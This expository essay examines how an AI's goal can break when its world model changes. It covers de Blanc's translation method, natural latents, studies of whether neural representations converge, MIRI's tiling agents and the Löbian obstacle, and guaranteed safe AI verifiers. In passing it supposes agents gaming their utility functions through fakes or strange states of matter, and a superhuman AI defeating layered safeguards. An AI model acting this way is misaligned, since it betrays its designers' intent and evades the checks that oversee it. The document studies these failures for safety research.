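Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples of a natural latent. In a container of gas at equilibrium, one can work out the temperature of the whole from any sizeable chunk, and given that temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are roughly independent. This is encouraging for de Blanc's original agent, whose formula may be undefined in quantum physics. A quantum model that makes the same predictions about the chunks, and explains what they have in common, must still contain enough information to determine the temperature.

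Someone still has to find the translation, and Wentworth and Lorell admit that agents must do the "hard work" of discovering which words refer to which latents. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to give exactly the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. An agent usually adopts a new model because the old one made a wrong prediction, so the programmers would have to choose observables that the old model was right about.

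Redundancy also excludes some of the goals that gave de Blanc's method trouble. The agent's observations don't reveal where the charging socket is or whether a diamond is real or a perfect fake, so neither can be a natural latent over those observations. Such concepts may still translate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee to Alice that they will. It also doesn't settle distinctions she never made. If her model had only one kind of carbon, her latent doesn't determine whether she wants diamonds made of carbon-14.

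Many things people value probably have the same problem. Two models could match on every physical fact about one of Yudkowsky's poisoning victims, and share every natural latent, without either representing the line people draw between "alive" and "dead".

### Do neural networks learn the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think that in practice different minds share many concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings beforehand. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve, whether they learn from text or pictures.

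A network represents each text or picture as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The numbers in two networks usually can't be compared directly, but both networks may place the same items close together. If the overall pattern is similar enough, a program can learn to translate one network's embeddings into the other's without being given any matched pairs.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built such a program for text. They gave it a million embeddings from each of two networks, with each set made from different texts. As in de Blanc's method, the program learned maps in both directions, and translating an embedding there and back had to return the original. They then tested whether each translated embedding was closer to its true counterpart than to any of the other 8,191 candidates.

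This worked for 82 to 100 percent of the texts, depending on the pair of networks. In six of the 20 pairings the embeddings already matched almost perfectly without translation, but the range was the same for the other 14, which didn't match at all before translation. This is strong evidence that text networks share structure that a program can use. The training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result, much as de Blanc had done.

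The translations were less reliable on material unlike the questions and Wikipedia answers the program had learned from. On medical records, some pairs still scored 100 percent, but one fell to 1 percent. An agent that changes its world model may have to apply its goal to situations even further from its experience.

The evidence is weaker for networks that learn from different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they used a vision network to find the ten most similar pictures and a language network to find the ten most similar captions, then compared the two sets. The overlap was larger for better language networks.

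Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks get higher scores by chance. Deeper networks do too, because researchers often report only the best match between any two layers, and more layers give more chances of a high match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times and measured how much similarity remained.

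They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. When they measured similarity with linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of the embeddings, its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured similarity by the overlap between neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks become more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this, arguing that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove the overall trend, so wider convergence "remains open".

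Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the agreement about neighbours. Among only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have another car as its neighbour because nothing more similar is available. In a larger collection, the vision network may find a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62.

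The overlap between vision and language did hold steady when the researchers scaled the neighbourhood to always cover the nearest 1 percent of items. They concluded that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests missing detail in the captions was not the whole problem.

Some of the similarity may come from the networks' common design rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language networks were more alike before training (CKA 0.864) than after it (0.612), though Gröger and colleagues found that CKA scores are easy to inflate. Researchers have not settled the matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but acknowledges that nobody agrees on what the networks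 are converging to.

Agreement on broad categories would help an AI with a new world model find diamonds among other stones, but it may not be enough. An agent that searches for the easiest way to satisfy its goal is likely to settle on a borderline case, such as a convincing fake or one of Yudkowsky's molecular paperclips, where the details of the category matter most.

Most of these studies also compare networks that represent finished texts and pictures, whereas an agent needs a model that predicts the results of its actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls the question of whether such models converge "largely unexplored".

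## What can a proof guarantee when the world model may be wrong?

A proof about an agent starts from a description of the agent and, usually, its surroundings. The conclusion holds for anything that fits the description. De Blanc's corridor example is simple enough to show what happens when the description is wrong.

Suppose the agent stands at the left end of what it believes is a four-square corridor and wants to reach the right end. Its designers give it a plan to move right three times. The proof that this works takes one line, because the moves lead from square a to b, from b to c and from c to d. But the corridor has five squares, so the agent carries out the plan perfectly and still stops one square short of the end. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies only to corridors with four squares.

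Now suppose the designers tell the agent to move right until its sensor shows the right end. They can prove that this works too. Every move shortens the distance to the end by one square, so the distance must eventually reach zero, and then the agent stops. This proof holds for a corridor of any finite length.

Feedback also helps when the agent's movements are unreliable. Suppose each attempted move succeeds 90 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. An agent that makes exactly three attempts then has a 72.9 percent chance (0.9³) of reaching the end of a four-square corridor. An agent that checks its sensor can keep trying until it arrives, which takes 3.33 attempts on average. Feedback also allows Yudkowsky's thermostat to work in most houses, even though it has no model of a house.

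The proof about the sensor still assumes that the corridor has a right end, that the sensor detects it there and nowhere else, and that nothing on the way can destroy the agent. In a ring-shaped corridor, the agent would walk forever. Feedback repairs only errors that show up in the sensor readings in time to be corrected.

It can't help with a goal that no sensor detects. Suppose the designers want the agent in square c because of the hidden charging socket. In the four-square corridor, they can prove that two programs get it there from the left end:

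- Move right twice.
- Move right until the sensor shows the right end, then step back once.

In the five-square corridor, "move right twice" leads to square 3, while "step back once" leads to square 4. At most one of these squares has the socket, and the sensor gives the same reading in both. The program that steps back uses feedback, but only about the end of the corridor. Likewise, an AI could observe only indirect signs of whether people are better off, such as what they say.

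### Why the institute wanted proofs

Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own code many times, and he worried that small risks would add up. Suppose each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging the AI's goal. The probability that the goal is still intact is 99.9 percent after a thousand rewrites, 37 percent after a million, and practically zero after a billion.

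Proofs can keep the risk of failure from growing with each rewrite. Yudkowsky explained why in a September 2005 mailing-list message, which MIRI quoted in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). If a formal system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because there are "no independent sources of failure". The system might still be inconsistent, in which case every rewrite could go wrong together, but a 1 percent chance of inconsistency remains 1 percent even after a billion rewrites.

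Yudkowsky (2006) took the computer chip as his model in a draft chapter that Oxford University Press published two years later as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Nobody can predict what an arbitrary program will compute, but engineers can build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Likewise, civil engineers can design a bridge that carries at least 30 tons, with a margin for safety, without knowing how much every possible structure would bear.

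Manufacturers can't patch a faulty circuit after they sell a chip, so engineers have a strong reason to prove the chip correct first. In these proofs, people choose the intermediate results and a computer checks the steps. Yudkowsky suggested, as one possibility rather than a design, that an AI might do both jobs when it changed its own code, and so keep its goals stable.

A proof of this kind covers little of what happens outside the chip. A verified chip multiplies correctly even when someone gives it the wrong numbers. Yudkowsky did expect an AI to correct its designers' mistakes about the world. He imagined Charles Babbage living before Copernicus, and programmers of the time building an AI while believing that the Sun orbits the Earth. If they understood inference better than astronomy, the AI could still discover that the Earth orbits the Sun. The example works because the AI's goal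 doesn't depend on the old astronomy. If the programmers had asked it to keep the heavenly spheres turning, better inference would have left it with a goal that referred to nothing real.

By 2013, the institute, by then called MIRI, was warning readers not to expect too much from proofs, using examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption scheme could also factor large numbers, which mathematicians believe is hard but have not proved. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message. Other attackers have learned secrets by measuring how much power a computer uses. In 2009 researchers broke a "provably secure" signature scheme whose four-page proof contained an error.

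MIRI concluded that nobody can be completely certain that a formal specification covers everything people care about, or that a proof is free of mistakes. It expected a specification of friendliness to be harder to get right than one of security. It still claimed that an AI with a proof "might work", while one without a proof "definitely won't work". The second claim is much stronger than the examples justify, and makes sense mainly for an AI that rewrites itself a great many times.

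The institute had also contributed to the confusion about what it wanted to prove. MIRI wrote that its staff avoided the phrase "provably Friendly" and that it couldn't find an example of Yudkowsky using it. If he had used it, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure. A year later, MIRI added that a reader had found him writing about "provably correct Friendly AI" in October 2008 without explaining the phrase.

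### Agents that trust their successors

An AI that approves its own rewrites by proof must be able to prove things about a more intelligent version of itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. The new agents approve others like themselves, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

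Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action serves its goal. The agent is considering building a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule.

1. The agent can't work out everything the successor will do. If it could, the successor would be no more intelligent than the agent is.
2. It therefore needs a general argument, such as "my successor acts only on what T proves, and whatever T proves is true".
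3. Löb's theorem blocks this argument. T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove.
4. The agent would have to check the successor's actions one by one, which it can't do.

MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. One way around it is to give the successor a weaker formal system that the agent's own system can prove reliable. But then each generation has a weaker system than the one before, and an agent that improves itself indefinitely will eventually run out of weaker systems to use.

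Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein later described these as partial solutions, and also reported that many of the difficulties carry over to early attempts to combine logic with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched results for agents that maximise expected utility without having to prove that their actions meet a criterion. They built on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

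According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, trust by proof assumes a deterministic logical system and axioms that all the agents share. The successor's conclusions will be true if those axioms are true, but if the axioms wrongly describe a world of classical atoms, the successor will inherit that mistake.

The successor also inherits the goal in the original vocabulary. Work on the Löbian obstacle aimed to keep a goal from changing as one agent builds the next. Even a complete solution wouldn't show how to express the goal in a different world model, so de Blanc's problem would remain unsolved.

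### A true theorem about a useless goal

Suppose the designers prove that their agent will always choose the action with the highest expected utility according to U, and that every rewritten version of it will do the same. This is roughly the proof about the agent's internals that Yudkowsky described to Goertzel in 2010. The proof can remain valid even if the agent stops doing anything its designers wanted.

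The 20-degree device used the formula U(T) = −|T − 20|, so its highest possible score is 0. Suppose the engineer makes the function return 0 for any state the formula doesn't apply to. Once the device adopts a physics in which the formula no longer applies to anything, every state scores 0. Every action then maximises U, so the theorem still holds even if the device lets the room freeze.

A partial change can be worse. Suppose the device still recognises ordinary rooms, but its new physics also includes strange states of matter that the formula doesn't cover. A room at 19 degrees scores −1, and a room full of strange matter scores 0, the highest possible score, so the device has a reason to turn the first into the second. The engineer could make unfamiliar states score minus a million, but then the device would put extreme effort into avoiding anything new, however harmless.

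De Blanc's translation would give the agent a usable utility function again, and the designers could prove that the agent maximises it. But the agent that wanted the third square in the short corridor would provably walk to the fourth square in the long one. To rule out such results, the designers would also have to prove that the translation preserves what they meant. They would need to define what they meant formally, in terms that apply in both models, and if they could do that, they wouldn't need the translation.

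This problem goes beyond the uncertainty that MIRI described. A specification may cover everything its designers care about in the world as they understand it, yet fail years later when the agent models the world differently.

It also weakens the argument about repeated risks. Suppose each major change of world model has an independent 5 percent chance of mistranslating the goal. After 20 changes, the probability that the goal has survived is about 36 percent, even if a proof covers every line of code the AI has written. An AI that keeps finding better ways to represent ordinary objects could run into the problem often, though revolutions in physics may be rare.

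### Proof under unknown physics

People on the institute's side of the debate knew that incomplete knowledge of physics was a problem. In an online discussion around 2010, one participant thought a proof checker in the first AI would be enough if people knew physics perfectly, since "math stays true even after a trillion steps". But the participant had no answer yet for unknown physics, which might defeat the AI's plans in a way its designers had not foreseen.

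Another participant thought this was too optimistic even for known physics. He said an AI might care only about keeping its Friendliness provable, and fill the universe with machinery for solving that problem without ever helping anyone. He also argued that an AI has to interpret its observations using some theory it already has, so its designers must give it a range of possible laws of physics to choose from using the evidence. The AI could not come to believe in a world outside that range, whatever it observed.

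AIXI-atomic, the agent that can believe only in classical atoms, is an extreme example. Letting the agent consider a wider range of physical laws would help, and a proof might cover every world those laws allow. But the designers would have to include the true laws without knowing what they are, and the AI's utility function would have to make sense under every set of laws in the range.

The same participant pointed out that uncertainty rarely prevents people from making the best decision they can. But the critics were objecting to guarantees, and even the best available decision may turn out badly.

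A world model can also fail without any new physics. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which researchers used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to make an oscillator. The resulting circuit used tracks on its board as a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The physics of radio was well understood, but a simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution, and a proof about the circuit diagram would have missed it.

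This is partly an argument for more verification. One forum commenter would rather stake the future of humanity on the consistency of the standard axioms of mathematics than on a physical containment scheme that nobody had yet figured out how to defeat, because there is no comparable method for assessing physical security. Someone replied that developers can use both. They will have to, since even perfectly verified software runs on a physical machine.

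### Was the institute's plan feasible?

A proof might also come too late, as Legg worried in 2008 in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, and that a provably safe design would be of little use to people who were already dead. He wanted researchers to make the first powerful AGI as safe as they could.

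The reply, apparently by a commenter named Vladimir Nesov, gave "provable" a modest meaning, saying it was "about knowing what you are doing". If someone really knew that a plan had a 1 percent chance of success, it would be "provably" safe with that probability, and worth using if disaster were otherwise 99.9 percent certain. He wanted a stricter proof for the algorithm itself, assuming reliable hardware, so that the AI would still be pursuing its target after a trillion steps. Yudkowsky wrote that he had wondered "Who's channeling me?" when he read this.

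In January 2013, Kaj Sotala and a co-author returned to the subject in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. As they understood it, the institute planned to develop a perfect theory of Friendly AI and then build a safe AGI before anyone else built an unsafe one. They expected that teams willing to use imperfect methods would build an AGI first. They also pointed out that the proof might be wrong, and that a working machine would contain shortcuts and compromises the theory didn't cover. For example, programmers had managed to build only toy versions of AIXI.

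They preferred a 40 percent chance of a safety measure that works 40 percent of the time to a 10 percent chance of complete safety. The first option gives a 16 percent chance of a good result, and the second gives 10 percent. They also wanted researchers to pursue both approaches at once.

Yudkowsky complained of "strawmanning" and replied that "The real gist of Friendly AI isn't some imaginary 100% perfect safety concept". The aim, he said, was to avoid an independent chance of failure at each of a billion self-modifications. He also rejected the figure of 40 percent, arguing that people who settle for such odds never examine their designs closely enough to discover that the real chance of success is about zero.

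He was right that a made-up 40 percent is no reason for confidence, but neither is a made-up 10 percent. His reply settles what the institute was claiming but doesn't address the objection about shortcuts. A theorem about an ideal agent doesn't automatically hold for a machine that only approximates it, and the machine's designers would need another proof to connect the two.

Other readers argued for several layers of protection. If two safeguards each miss 10 percent of failures, and their misses are independent, only 1 percent of failures get past both. Someone objected that the misses wouldn't be independent, because a superhuman AI would find a single weakness that defeated every layer. Yudkowsky accepted automatic tripwires as a fallback because they might reveal that a design was unsafe in time to abandon it, but he feared that developers would instead fix the immediate fault and carry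 on.

The case for working on proofs depended largely on how quickly the first AGI would improve itself. Sotala and his co-author conceded that if an explosive rise in intelligence was certain, the institute might be right to work on proofs even with little hope of success, but they didn't think anyone knew that such a rise would happen.

The institute's side accepted part of their forecast that year. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker explaining MIRI's turn to technical research said that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Such a system would look very different from one designed for safety from the start. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, and their developers don't write out a utility function or a list of axioms that one could prove such theorems about.

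### Guaranteed safe AI

More recent proposals call for proofs about an AI's effects on the world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued for building AGIs that provably satisfy human-specified requirements. They called this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They expected it to become feasible soon, because advanced AI would help write the proofs and work out what goes on inside neural networks.

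In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and a large group of co-authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

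In the corridor, the specification might require the agent to finish at the right end. If the world model has a corridor of exactly four squares, the verifier accepts the plan to move right three times. If the model allows any length from four to a hundred squares, the verifier rejects that plan but accepts "move right until the sensor shows the right end". Including people's uncertainty in the model therefore leads to a more robust plan. But the guarantee no longer applies if the model is wrong in a way that nobody allowed for.

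This arrangement gives some protection against ontological crises. The specification is written in terms of a model that people can inspect, and the AI may use a different model for its own predictions. If the AI discovers that atoms aren't fundamental, the specification keeps its meaning in the humans' model. However, people must then find out that their model is inadequate and translate the specification themselves.

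Until they do, the verifier may approve dangerous plans. Suppose the home robot again proposes to seal the air vents, and the verifier's world model leaves out carbon monoxide. The plan would pass even if the robot's own, better model included the gas, because the verifier doesn't use that model.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed research in this direction. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) suggested to the agency that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs may be the answer. The plan assumes that people will "eventually" be able to build models that humans can audit and that capture the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. ARIA therefore treats an obstacle that Goertzel and Pitt had called possibly insurmountable as a research task. In August 2026, the agency moved this work into a wider area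 called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

Critics doubt that the models will ever be good enough. Andrew Dickson argued on LessWrong in 2024 that researchers would not obtain strong proofs about AI systems in the physical world, and could at best prove things about rough approximations over short periods. Omohundro has replied by pointing to a European tradition of verified scientific computing, in which a program calculates a range that provably contains the solution to an equation. He thought the accuracy people need for safety depends on how strong their adversaries are.

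Verified ranges deal well with rounding errors and imprecise measurements. Suppose the engineer knows only that the heater produces between 950 and 1,050 watts. A program could then prove that, according to the engineer's equations, the room will settle between, say, 19 and 21 degrees. But if the equations leave out an open window, the real room may settle at 12 degrees despite the proof.

### Cheaper proofs

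Proofs used to take so much work that there was good reason to doubt anyone would verify a large AI system. That is changing because AI systems now write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described how programmers could use this ability. A person writes a formal specification, and an AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. The person can then check the proof with a small proof checker instead of trusting the AI. He called this "vericoding". It largely removes one of MIRI's two doubts from 2013, that the proof might contain an undetected error. The other doubt, about whether the specification captures what people care about, remains.

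A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it doesn't test whether a premise such as "the corridor has four squares" is true. An agent could use that premise to prove that three moves lead to the right end, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. If the corridor is actually longer, the agent would still stop in square 4, short of the right end.

Tegmark also hopes that AI systems will turn much of what neural networks know into ordinary code that people can verify. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted. Extraction could produce much better world models than people would write by hand. But an extracted model can also be wrong, and if it describes the world in unfamiliar terms, someone still has to work out which parts of it correspond to the things the specification refers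 to.

If proofs take little compute, it is practical to check a plan against thousands of possible world models. If the plan works in every straight corridor from four to a hundred squares long, nobody needs to measure the corridor first. But someone has to decide which models to include, and that decision depends on evidence about the world. An AI could prove any number of theorems about straight corridors without learning whether its own corridor forms a ring.
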